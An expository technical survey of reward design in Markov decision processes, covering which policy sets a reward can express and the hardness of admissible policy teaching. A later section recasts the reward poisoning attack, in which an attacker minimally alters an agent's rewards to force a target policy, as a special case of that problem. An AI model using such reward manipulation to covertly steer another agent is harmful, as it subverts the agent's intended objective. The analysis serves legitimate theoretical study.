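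The simplest useful case is a world with two rooms, A and B, and two actions, 1 and 2. A coin toss decides which room the agent is in at each step, whatever the agent does, so it spends half its time in each. The agent controls only how often it takes action 2 in each room. The possible pairs of frequencies form a square whose corners are the policies 11, 12, 21 and 22, where 12 takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B. Policies 11 and 22 are at opposite corners, and so are 12 and 21.

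The score is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, so a reward defines a direction in this space. The best policies are those whose occupancy measures lie farthest in that direction. In the square, the farthest point is usually a corner, but if the direction is perpendicular to a side, both corners of that side tie, along with everything between them. In general, the optimal occupancy measures form a face of the polytope (*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, 2026), which can be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side or, if all policies tie, the whole polytope.

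### One policy at a time

For any deterministic policy, there is a reward that singles it out. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give one in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). The reward is 1 for the target policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action. A policy's score is then 1 minus twice the share of time it spends on other actions, so only a policy that agrees with the target in every state it visits can score the maximum of 1.

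Such a policy may still differ from the target in states that neither visits, and the two then correspond to the same point. This matters little unless something pushes the agent off its usual path.

No reward can make a stochastic policy the only optimal one. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners, so its score is the same weighted average of the scores of the deterministic policies at those corners. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and equals it only when all the terms are equal, so the stochastic policy can be optimal only if those deterministic policies tie. In the two-room world, the policy that chooses by coin toss in both rooms is at the centre of the square. To make it optimal, the designer has to reward both actions equally in each room, and then every policy is optimal. Someone who wants a guard to patrol unpredictably can therefore write a reward that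 permits random routes, but not one that requires them.

This limit does not apply to agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which Wu and colleagues use to model imperfect rationality. Such an agent has a unique best policy, which is stochastic. But the bonus is not a linear function of occupancy, so it is not a reward in the sense used here.

Limits on where the designer can place rewards can also prevent a policy from being singled out. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and the designer can add reward on only one square. Two routes pass through that square and end at the same goal. Two others miss it and end at a different goal. Within each pair, the routes collect the same total whatever the designer adds, so no route can be made uniquely best, even though each is a corner of the polytope.

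### Containment and realisation

There are two quite different things a designer might ask of a reward when several policies are acceptable.

Containment requires every policy within ε of the best score to belong to the wanted set. The formula in the first section asks for this. The designer can meet the requirement by choosing one wanted policy and making it uniquely best, then scaling up the rewards until its lead reaches ε. This works for any non-empty set of deterministic policies, as long as the set does not separate policies that differ only in unvisited states. (Choosing the member that makes this cheapest is a hard problem.)

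Realisation is stricter, since every wanted policy must be good under the reward and every other deterministic policy must be worse than all the wanted ones.

Realisation has a practical use, even though an agent can follow only one policy at a time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that expressing a task is trivial if the task is just a deterministic policy. But they argue that training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, such as those in robotics, so the reward also has to rank the inferior policies that training might produce. In a standard grid world with a goal and a fire, for example, a designer may want the reward to rank walking into the fire below standing still, although neither is optimal.

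A large margin does not solve this problem, because it says nothing about which of the failures beyond ε are worse.

### The wish for the same action in both rooms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study realisation through a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by reward alone. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. They define two versions of realisation, and in both, every wanted policy must beat every unwanted one. The range version allows the wanted policies to have different scores, while the exact version requires them to tie, which makes them all optimal. Any reward that achieves the exact version therefore also achieves the range version.

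Suppose Alice wants Bob to take the same action in both rooms and does not mind which. The wanted policies are 11 and 22. Their occupancy measures, in the order (A,1), (A,2), (B,1), (B,2), are

- 11: (½, 0, ½, 0)
- 22: (0, ½, 0, ½)

and the unwanted ones are

- 12: (½, 0, 0, ½)
- 21: (0, ½, ½, 0).

The midpoint of the first pair is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and so is the midpoint of the second. Scores are linear, so for every reward

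$$\rho^{11}+\rho^{22}=\rho^{12}+\rho^{21}.$$

If both wanted policies scored higher than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward can meet Alice's wish, even in the range version. Abel and colleagues use the opposite wish, for a different action in each state, which fails for the same reason.

Suppose Alice accepts any policy except 22. By the identity, if 11, 12 and 21 tie, then 22 must tie with them, so the exact version is impossible. The range version is possible. If she gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, then 11, 12 and 21 score 1, ½ and ½, and 22 scores 0.

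With four policies there are 15 possible wanted sets, not counting the empty one:

| Wanted set | Number of such sets | Exact version | Range version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Possible | Possible |
| Two that differ in one room | 4 | Possible | Possible |
| Two that differ in both rooms | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Three policies | 4 | Impossible | Possible |
| All four | 1 | Possible | Possible |

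So 9 of the 15 sets have an exact reward and 13 have a range reward.

Abel and colleagues prove that rewards also cannot express some orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The same sum explains both. A wanted set is itself a simple ordering of policies, with the wanted ones ranked above the rest. For trajectories, suppose the agent visits A and then B, choosing between the same two actions in each. The two trajectories with matching actions contain, between them, the same rewards at the same times as the two with different actions, so the two pairs have the same total reward. No reward can therefore rank both matching trajectories above both of the others.

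### Why the transitions do not rescue it

The midpoints coincide because actions do not affect which room comes next. When actions do affect the next room, the four points no longer form a square, but Abel and colleagues state that still no reward works, whatever the transitions or the discount factor. A step in the proof of their algorithm explains why.

Suppose every policy visits every state, and a reward realises a set of policies. Any optimal policy π* must be in the set, and every other member can be changed into π* one state at a time without leaving the set. By the identity from the previous section, there is a state where the member differs from π* and where switching to the action of π* does not lower its score. The new policy scores at least as well as a member, so it must be a member too. Repeating this step eventually produces π*.

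Every set of policies that a reward can realise is therefore connected, meaning that any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. No reward can realise the set containing only 11 and 22, because these policies differ in both rooms and every such path between them goes through 12 or 21.

The same objection applies to larger tasks. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid allows one policy for each direction, and these policies choose different actions in every square. In a summary for a wider audience, Abel and colleagues give the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both routes are optimal, both directions are optimal on every square of the circuit, so an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares does just as well.

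The exact version has an even simpler criterion when every policy visits every state: the set must consist of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. This is necessary because a policy is optimal in that case if and only if each of its actions has the highest optimal Q-value in its state, so tied actions can be combined freely across states. It is sufficient because a reward of 1 for each permitted action and −1 for every other action makes exactly those policies optimal. A reward can therefore always ban particular actions in particular states, but it cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another.

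### Testing a wish

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes the occupancy measures of the wanted policies and of what they call the fringe, the unwanted policies that differ from a wanted one in a single state. It then solves a linear programme to find a reward under which all the wanted policies tie and beat every fringe policy by the largest possible gap. The reward works if that gap is positive, and no reward works if it is zero. For the range version, the programme doesn't require the wanted policies to tie.

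The fringe is enough for the same reason that the neighbours are enough for a single target. The switches that lead from an unwanted policy to an optimal one must pass through the fringe before entering the set, so some fringe policy scores at least as high as the unwanted policy.

The test takes polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input includes the full list of wanted policies. A designer who permits four of the five actions in each of the 16 squares of the child's map would have to list 4<sup>16</sup> policies, or about 4.3 billion. In such cases it is better to use the list of permitted actions directly.

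The test also depends on allowing any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues show that if rewards must come from a fixed finite list, deciding whether any choice of rewards satisfies a given set of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. In their proof, each reward is 0 or 1 and stands for "false" or "true" in a logical formula. A comparison between two policies forces one clause of the formula to hold, so finding the rewards means finding values that make the formula true.

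One reward may have to work in several environments. The designer can put the constraints for all of them into one linear programme, but a set of policies that is expressible in each environment separately may not be expressible in all of them together. In Abel and colleagues' example, where the reward depends only on the state, the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other, so a reward that makes staying attractive in the first environment encourages the wrong action in the second. If the designer can also reward actions, a reward of 1 for the wanted actions and −1 for the others works in both environments.

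### How common are impossible wishes?

Abel and colleagues ran their test on random sets of policies in small random environments, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set had two policies. They varied six features in turn: the numbers of states, actions and wanted policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the wanted policies differed. In almost every setting, no reward could single out some of the sets. The share of sets that a reward could single out fell as the sets grew and, most strikingly, as the wanted policies became less alike.

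If every policy visits every state, connectedness means that a pair of policies has a suitable reward only if the two are neighbours. Four states and three actions allow 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 deterministic policies. Each has 8 neighbours among the other 80, so a random pair has a one in ten chance of having a suitable reward. With five states, each policy has 10 neighbours among the other 242, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If sets of any size are allowed, an even smaller share has a suitable reward in the exact version. The standard environment has 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401 lists of permitted actions, but about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> sets of policies.

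These numbers understate what rewards can do in practice. Designers do not choose the policies they want at random, and many ordinary rules ban certain actions, which a reward can always express. The results are more worrying for rules that require consistency, such as "pick a side of the road and keep to it".

In a separate experiment, Abel and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm in a grid world with a goal and a fire, where each move had a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The wanted set contained two very cautious policies that, next to the fire, move only in directions where a slip cannot carry the agent into it. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that this does not make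 the usual reward worse, since it expresses a different aim.

### Several rewards instead of one

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) restates the range version geometrically. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region containing them. A reward and threshold can put every wanted policy at or above the threshold and every unwanted policy below it if and only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. For "same action in both rooms", the hulls are the two diagonals of the square, which cross at the centre.

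Miura's remedy is to use several rewards, each with its own threshold, and accept a policy only if it meets every threshold. Each threshold cuts the space along a flat surface, and together they can enclose a region that contains the wanted points and excludes the unwanted ones, provided that no unwanted point lies in the convex hull of the wanted ones. Deterministic policies correspond to corners of the polytope, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points in it, so for these policies the condition holds unless a wanted and an unwanted policy have the same occupancy measure. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unwanted policies, and often needs far fewer.

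Two rewards are enough to single out the policies that take the same action in both rooms. The first reward is 1 for action 2 in room A, −1 for action 2 in room B, and 0 otherwise. The second is the negative of the first. A policy passes if it scores at least −¼ on both. Policies 11 and 22 score 0 on both, so they pass. Policies 12 and 21 each score −½ on one of the two, so they fail.

But the agent may also use stochastic policies. The policy that tosses a coin in each room scores 0 on both rewards and also passes, even though its actions in the two rooms match only half the time. Adding more thresholds would not exclude it, because the region they enclose is always convex. If that region contains 11 and 22, it also contains the point halfway between them, which is this policy. Miura's result covers only the policies on the designer's two lists, and here both lists contain only deterministic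 policies.

The agent must also satisfy several constraints at once instead of maximising a single total, which calls for a different kind of algorithm. Miura's thresholds separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but do not rank the acceptable ones. The paper proves when suitable rewards exist but gives no algorithm for checking the conditions.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

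Skalse and Abate ask which orderings of all policies, including stochastic ones, a single reward can reproduce. They prove that when there are several objectives, a single reward can reproduce an ordering only if the ordering follows a weighted sum of those objectives. Suppose one action benefits only Ann and the other benefits only Bob, and the designer ranks policies by the score of whichever of them does worse. Always taking the same action leaves one of them with 0, while tossing a coin gives each of them ½. The designer therefore prefers a stochastic policy to both of the deterministic policies it mixes, and no single reward can reproduce that ordering. Other common rules, such as giving one objective absolute priority over another or maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold, also fail except in degenerate cases.

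Rewards fail to capture standard forms of risk aversion for a different reason. Many people would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the total under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other. A designer therefore cannot apply any of the standard risk-averse utility functions to the total by changing the reward for each step.

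This result covers every sequence of states and actions that one can write down, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a bent version may exist in a particular environment, such as one that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state. They discount this because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one. That objection is fair when an agent is sent into unknown surroundings, but it has less force in this literature, where designers usually know the transitions.

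The same issue arises with tasks about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can return and penalise all the others. But that list depends on the transitions, so except in trivial cases no single reward expresses the task in every environment.

### Letting the reward depend on the past

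Someone who believes that rewards can express any goal might object that the reward in these examples should be allowed to depend on what the agent did in room A, since the right action in room B depends on it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts with a designer's preferences over histories, the records of everything the agent has observed and done. If those preferences meet the four standard conditions of expected-utility theory, a utility function represents them, and the designer can reward the agent at each step by the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far. This always works, but it may require remembering the entire history. On the child's map, with up to five actions per square, there are up to 5<sup>20</sup> walks of 20 steps, or about 95 trillion. One of the four conditions is that the designer can compare any two outcomes.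 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this excludes goals involving values nobody can weigh against each other.

For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same step before two histories may shrink the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. This factor acts as a discount factor and can vary from step to step. Wanting the same action in both rooms breaks the condition, because the designer prefers action 1 in room B after action 1 in room A, but prefers action 2 in room B after action 2 in room A.

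Adding a little memory to the state is often enough. Suppose the state includes the agent's first action as well as the room. The designer can then permit either action on the first step and only the remembered action after that. This is a list of permitted actions, so a reward exists. The number of states grows from two to six, because each room now has three versions, for no action yet, action 1 and action 2. The child's map would grow from 16 states to 96.

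A reward machine does this systematically. It is an automaton that moves between a finite number of internal states as events happen and gives rewards as it does so. Adding its state to the agent's own makes the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms still work, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains. But a finite automaton has only a fixed amount of memory. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) note in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that it cannot express tasks that require unlimited counting, and they propose a richer language that can. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, which is a memory with no fixed limit, but warns that larger state spaces can slow learning severely because the agent has more to explore.

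## What changes when any admissible policy will do?

A designer can always choose rewards that keep an agent to a list of permitted actions, but finding the smallest change to the rewards that does so can be very hard. Banihashem and colleagues call this problem admissible policy teaching. The designer lists the permitted actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits, regardless of what it specifies for other states.

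As in the single-target problem, the agent plans in advance and knows the true transitions but sees only the designed reward. It may adopt any deterministic policy whose score is less than ε below the best. Let OPT<sub>ε</sub>(*R*) be the set of all such policies under the reward *R*, and Π<sub>adm</sub> the set of admissible policies. The designer solves

$$\min_{R}\ \max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)}\Bigl(\lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)\subseteq\Pi_{\mathrm{adm}}.$$

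The constraint ensures that every policy the agent might choose is admissible. The objective weighs the design cost against the agent's score under the original reward, which still describes the task. λ is the amount of design cost the designer would accept for one more unit of score, so with λ = 0 only the design cost counts. The designer cannot tell which near-optimal policy the agent will pick, so the objective takes a maximum, which evaluates each reward by the worst of these policies.

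A solution exists whenever at least one policy is admissible, because the designer can always make that policy best and scale up the rewards until its lead reaches ε.

### One state and three actions

Suppose the agent has one state and three actions, with original rewards of 5, 4 and 1. The designer forbids the action worth 5 and wants a margin of 0.5. With one state, a policy's score is the reward for its action, so the reward for some permitted action has to exceed the reward for the forbidden one by 0.5.

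The action worth 4 is 1 behind the forbidden action, so the designer has to shift the gap by 1.5 to put it 0.5 ahead. The smallest change splits the shift equally, lowering the 5 to 4.25 and raising the 4 to 4.75. The reward of 1 stays the same. The size of this change is the square root of 0.75² + 0.75², or about 1.06. A designer who only penalised the forbidden action would have to lower its reward to 3.5, a change of 1.5.

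The agent now takes the action originally worth 4, so its performance falls from 5 to 4. No choice of rewards can avoid that loss, because 4 is the most that a permitted action earns.

### The attack as a special case

Now shorten the list until it permits only one action, the target policy's, in each state that the target policy visits. Every admissible policy then behaves exactly like the target policy and has the same score under the original reward. The performance term becomes a constant, and the designer is left with

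$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)\subseteq\{\pi:\ \pi(s)=\pi_\dagger(s)\ \text{wherever}\ \mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s)>0\}.$$

This is the reward poisoning attack on a planning agent. An attacker and a protective designer therefore solve the same problem with different lists of permitted actions. In the one-state example, an attacker who wants the agent to take the action worth 4 and a teacher who wants to stop it from taking the action worth 5 would choose the same rewards.

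This version of the attack is slightly more general than Rakhsha and colleagues' programme because it does not assume that every policy visits every state. It treats policies that differ only in states the target never visits as the same policy, so it does not require a gap between them, which would be impossible to create.

### Why more freedom makes the problem harder

A longer list of permitted actions can only help the designer, because any reward that works for the shorter list still works for the longer one. But the designer must also choose which admissible policy to promote.

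With several admissible policies, the set of acceptable rewards is usually no longer convex. Suppose one action is forbidden, two are permitted and ε is 0.5. Rewards of 0 for the forbidden action and 0.5 and −0.5 for the permitted ones are acceptable, and so are rewards of 0, −0.5 and 0.5. But their average gives every action a reward of 0, which is not acceptable because the actions tie.

The designer could solve the single-target problem for each admissible policy and keep the best result. Rakhsha and colleagues' solver took 0.04 seconds per policy on a 20-state chain. At that speed, solving for every admissible policy on the child's map, with four permitted actions per square, could take more than five years. Each extra square would multiply the time by four.

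Banihashem and colleagues prove that no efficient method can even come close in every case, unless all NP-hard problems turn out to be easy. For any constant *p* between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish environments in which the cheapest suitable reward costs at most ξ from environments in which it costs more than

$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

An efficient algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a cost within this factor of the optimum. The result holds with λ = 0 and for any fixed margin and discount factor. When *p* is close to 0, the factor is close to the square root of |S| × |A|, which is 20 for 100 states and four actions.

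### The reduction from exact cover

The proof turns a known hard puzzle, called exact cover by three-element sets, into a reward design problem. In the puzzle there are 3*k* people and a list of possible teams of three. The task is to choose *k* teams from the list so that everyone is on exactly one team.

The environment has a state for each person, a state for each team and one control state. The agent starts each run by moving at random to a person's state or the control state. In a person's state, the permitted actions lead to the teams that include that person, and a forbidden action leads to a dead end. Team states start with a reward of 0. The other rewards are set so that joining a team beats the forbidden action by the required margin only if the designer raises that team's reward to about 1. Each person therefore needs at least one team with a raised reward.

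The control state limits how many teams the designer can raise. Its forbidden action leads to a random team, so every raised team makes that action more attractive. The permitted action keeps its lead only if the raises total no more than about *k*.

With *k* teams of three, the designer can cover all 3*k* people only if nobody is on two teams. If the list contains *k* such teams, called an exact cover, the designer raises each of their rewards by 1, a total change of size √*k*. For six people and a list that includes 123 and 456, the change has size √2. If the list is 123, 345 and 156, everyone is on some team, but no two teams include everyone. Raising the rewards of all three would make the forbidden action in the control state too attractive.

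The designer would then have to change rewards in a person's state or the control state as well. To make the total change large, the construction includes many copies of those states, each of which needs its own change. The copies create the large factor in the theorem, but they also make the hard cases enormous. With *p* = ½ and γ = 0.9, the formula in the proof gives about 3.3 billion copies of each person's state even in the three-team example. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, which is enough for the proof, but the result gives little idea of how hard the problem is in a small environment.

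The difficulty also disappears if the designer is willing to change the rewards a lot. Let Δ<sub>ρ</sub> be the amount by which the best policy outscores the best admissible policy under the original reward, and μ<sub>min</sub> the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in any state. Subtracting (Δ<sub>ρ</sub> + ε)/μ<sub>min</sub> from the reward of every forbidden action makes every inadmissible policy score at least ε less than the best admissible one. Admissible policies keep their original scores, so the agent will choose one that scores within ε of the best of them. In the one-state example, this penalty lowers the reward of 5 to 3.5.

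A robot's owner who can set any reward could therefore just use a large penalty. The hardness theorem matters to someone who has to pay for changes to the reward or hide them.

### The same difficulty with a budget

Zhang and Parkes showed in 2008 that policy teaching is harder when the principal must choose the policy as well as the incentives. If the principal already has one policy in mind, a linear programme finds the incentives, as Zhang and colleagues also show in their later paper. Finding the best policy that the principal can induce within a limited budget is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes prove this with the knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of limited capacity has to choose the most valuable set of items. Their agent passes the items one at a time and can take or leave each of them. Taking an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the principal the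 item's value. The principal has to compensate the agent for the weight, so the budget corresponds to the bag's capacity.

In practice, they solve the problem with a mixed integer programme that has a variable for each state-action pair, equal to 1 if the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The method worked for environments with 20 states and five actions. They left open whether the problem stays hard when the principal has no spending limit and maximises value minus payments. That objective is closer in form to the trade-off between cost and performance here.

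Some environments allow good approximations. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, limit the sum of all bonuses and assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so they need no margin. Their problem is also NP-hard. But if the environment is a tree, where each state can be reached from only one other, their algorithm gives the principal at least as much reward as the best plan within the budget, provided it may exceed that budget by a small fraction α. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states and 1/α.

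The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree, which is possible because a bonus with no waste leaves the agent exactly as well off as it would be with no bonus. What the agent expects to gain at a state therefore does not depend on the bonuses further down the tree. A second algorithm handles deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps. The exact-cover construction is not a tree, since several people can lead to the same team, and its difficulty comes from those shared states. But Ben-Porat and colleagues' guarantees are for the sum of bonuses, so they do not carry over directly to admissible policy teaching.

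### Choosing a policy first

Banihashem and colleagues replace their original problem with a surrogate in which the designer chooses an admissible policy π together with the reward:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathrm{adm}},\,R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)\subseteq\{\pi':\ \pi'(s)=\pi(s)\ \text{wherever}\ \mu^{\pi}(s)>0\}.$$

Once π is fixed, the rest is the single-target problem. The surrogate is still NP-hard to approximate within the same factor, but an algorithm can now search through policies and compute the cost of each.

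The surrogate is stricter than the designer needs, because the chosen policy must also beat other admissible policies by ε. Suppose a forbidden action earns 0, two permitted actions earn 1 each and ε is 0.5. The original problem requires no change to these rewards, but the surrogate requires a gap of 0.5 between the two permitted actions. The designer could create it by raising one reward to 1.25 and lowering the other to 0.75, a change of about 0.35 in Euclidean norm.

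Any solution to the surrogate also satisfies the constraint of the original problem, and its objective value is above the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

To prove this, Banihashem and colleagues start with the best reward for the original problem and take a policy that is optimal under it. In each state this policy visits, they lower the reward for every other action by ε/μ<sub>min</sub>. This gives the policy its margin, and the total change is no larger than the bound.

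In the state with two equally good actions, the bound is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, while the actual difference is 0.35. The bound can be much looser in larger environments. With 25 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and a smallest share of time of 0.01, the bound is 100, twice the largest reward in any of the paper's experiments.

### When actions do not affect the next state

The problem becomes easy if every action in a state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, as in the world with two rooms and a coin toss. The agent's actions then don't affect which states it visits later, so the designer can deal with each state separately. The share of time μ(*s*) that the agent spends in a state *s* is also the same for every policy, so a score margin of ε requires a gap of ε/μ(*s*) between the rewards in that state.

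In each state, the designer promotes the permitted action *a*\* with the highest original reward. The designed rewards depend on a threshold *x*, which is the solution of

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[\bar R(s,a)-x\bigr]^+=x+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}-\bar R(s,a^*),$$

where [*y*]<sup>+</sup> is *y* if *y* is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer lowers every other action worth more than *x* to *x*, gives *a*\* a reward of *x* + ε/μ(*s*) and leaves the remaining rewards alone. Rewards in states that the agent never visits also stay the same. The left side of the equation is the total reduction and the right side is the increase for *a*\*. If the two were unequal, moving *x* slightly in one direction would lower the cost.

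In the one-state example, the equation is 5 − *x* = *x* + 0.5 − 4, which gives *x* = 4.25, and the rewards are again 4.25, 4.75 and 1. If the agent had the same three actions in both rooms of the coin-toss world, it would spend half its time in each, so the gap would have to be 1 instead of 0.5. The designed rewards would be 4, 5 and 1 in both rooms, at a total cost of 2.

Promoting the best permitted action always requires the smallest change to the reward here. Suppose a designer promoted a worse permitted action, then swapped its designed reward with that of the best one. The best action would now have the margin, and the new reward would be at least as close to the original as before, because the larger designed reward would go to the action with the larger original reward. In the one-state example, promoting the action worth 1 over both others would require a change of about 3.34. The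 admissible policy that requires the smallest change is therefore also the one that performs best, and λ makes no difference.

### Bounds for general environments

When actions do affect the next state, the admissible policy that performs best may be expensive to promote. Banihashem and colleagues have no formula for the best compromise, but they bound its value. Let Φ be the design cost of the surrogate's solution plus λ times the performance it gives up, compared with the best policy when nothing is forbidden. One pair of bounds uses the score gap Δ<sub>ρ</sub>:

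$$\Bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Bigr)\Delta_\rho\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Bigl(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Bigr)\Delta_\rho+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

The other pair uses Q-values. For each admissible policy, find the state on its path where its action falls furthest below the best action in original Q-value. Then choose the admissible policy for which this largest shortfall is smallest, and call that shortfall Δ<sub>Q</sub>. The bounds are

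$$\Bigl(\lambda\mu_{\min}+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Bigr)\Delta_Q\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Bigl(\lambda+\sqrt{|S|}\Bigr)\Delta_Q+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}.$$

Both upper bounds come from the same construction. The designer picks an admissible policy and raises the reward for each action on its path by that action's shortfall in Q-value. Each state on the path then has the same value as it had under the original best policy. The designer also lowers the rewards for all other actions in those states, which creates the margin and accounts for the last term.

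The two upper bounds come from promoting different policies. The first uses the best admissible policy, whose shortfalls, weighted by the time it spends in each state, add up to Δ<sub>ρ</sub>. Their unweighted total is therefore at most Δ<sub>ρ</sub>/μ<sub>min</sub>. The second uses the policy that defines Δ<sub>Q</sub>. It has at most |S| shortfalls, none larger than Δ<sub>Q</sub>, so their Euclidean norm is at most √|S| × Δ<sub>Q</sub>.

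For the one-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both gaps are 1, and Φ is 1.06 + 1 = 2.06. Both pairs of bounds give a range from 1.05 to 2.87. The range is much wider in an environment with rarely visited states. With 25 states and a smallest share of time of 0.01, the factor multiplying the gap is 101 in the first upper bound and 6 in the second, but both bounds contain the same large margin term. The lower bounds do not account for the margin. If the best policy is already admissible but leads by less than ε, both lower bounds are zero, even though the designer may have to change the rewards to widen the lead.

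The QGreedy algorithm computes Δ<sub>Q</sub>. It finds the permitted action with the smallest shortfall in each state, then finds the state where this shortfall is largest. A policy can do better only by avoiding that state, so QGreedy deletes it, along with every action that might lead there and any state that has no actions left, and repeats the search. It stops once it has deleted a possible starting state and returns the policy from the round whose largest shortfall was smallest. Each round removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states.

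### Constrain and Optimize

QGreedy keeps each shortfall small but pays no attention to total performance. Promoting the best admissible policy does the opposite and ignores the design cost. Banihashem and colleagues' main algorithm, Constrain and Optimize, considers both:

1. Start with the admissible policy that scores best under the original reward, and calculate the cost of promoting it.
2. List the states this policy visits, with the largest shortfall in Q-value first. These are the states where the policy's action is likely to be most expensive to promote.
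3. In the first state on the list, forbid the policy's current action for now, and find the best-scoring admissible policy that remains.
4. Calculate the cost of promoting the new policy. If cost minus λ times score is lower than before, adopt the new policy, keep the ban and return to step 2. Otherwise lift the ban and try the next state.
5. Stop when no state on the list gives an improvement, and return the reward that promotes the current policy.

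The algorithm always stops, because it permanently bans another action each time it adopts a policy, and there are finitely many actions to ban. It starts by promoting the best admissible policy, and its result is never worse than that. But it may stop at a policy that no single ban improves, and Banihashem and colleagues give no guarantee of how close that policy is to the optimum.

Calculating the cost of a policy is complicated because policies may leave some states unvisited. A policy that deviates from the target policy in one state may then reach states where the target policy doesn't specify an action. Its actions in those states affect how much time it spends in the state where it deviated. Banihashem and colleagues use the smallest share of time that any such policy could spend in that state, and require a Q-value gap of ε divided by this share. The resulting programme is convex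 and always produces the required score margin, but the cost of the reward may exceed the minimum by up to the norm of the vector of required gaps.

### Three small worlds

Banihashem and colleagues compared four choices of policy to promote in three simulated navigation tasks. In each task, reaching a goal sends the agent back to the start, so it can collect the goal's reward repeatedly. The experiments used γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The table gives the surrogate's objective, which is design cost minus score under the original reward, so lower values are better.

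| World | Best policy, ignoring the ban | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain and Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The policies in the first column of results are inadmissible in all three worlds and are included only for comparison. Even they have a design cost, because the designer has to widen their margin to ε.

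In the cliff world, the goal gives a reward of 20 and every other action gives a reward of −1. The designer suspects that the description of the cliff's edge is unreliable and forbids every action that leads there. Constrain and Optimize kept the policy it started with, which takes a longer route to the goal. QGreedy's policy moved back and forth between the start and the square below it and never reached the goal. It earned −1 at every step, so its score was −1, and its design cost was 2.93. QGreedy checks only how much each single step loses, and no step on this path loses much.

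In the grass-and-mud world, the designer wants to preserve the grass, but the agent gets a reward of 10 for each grass square it walks on. The mud square gives −2, ordinary squares −1 and each of the two goals 50. Under these rewards, the agent crosses the grass to reach a goal. The best admissible policy goes round the grass to the same goal, while Constrain and Optimize sends the agent to the other goal. That policy collects less reward, but promoting it takes a small enough change to the rewards that the objective falls from 9.46 to 7.92.

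Banihashem and colleagues also varied λ and ε. A higher λ favoured the best admissible policy, which scores highest of the three admissible choices. A higher margin ε hurt it more than it hurt QGreedy or Constrain and Optimize, probably because these two consider the design cost when choosing a policy. They report that Constrain and Optimize consistently outperformed both alternatives, although it only tied with the best admissible policy in the cliff world at the standard settings.

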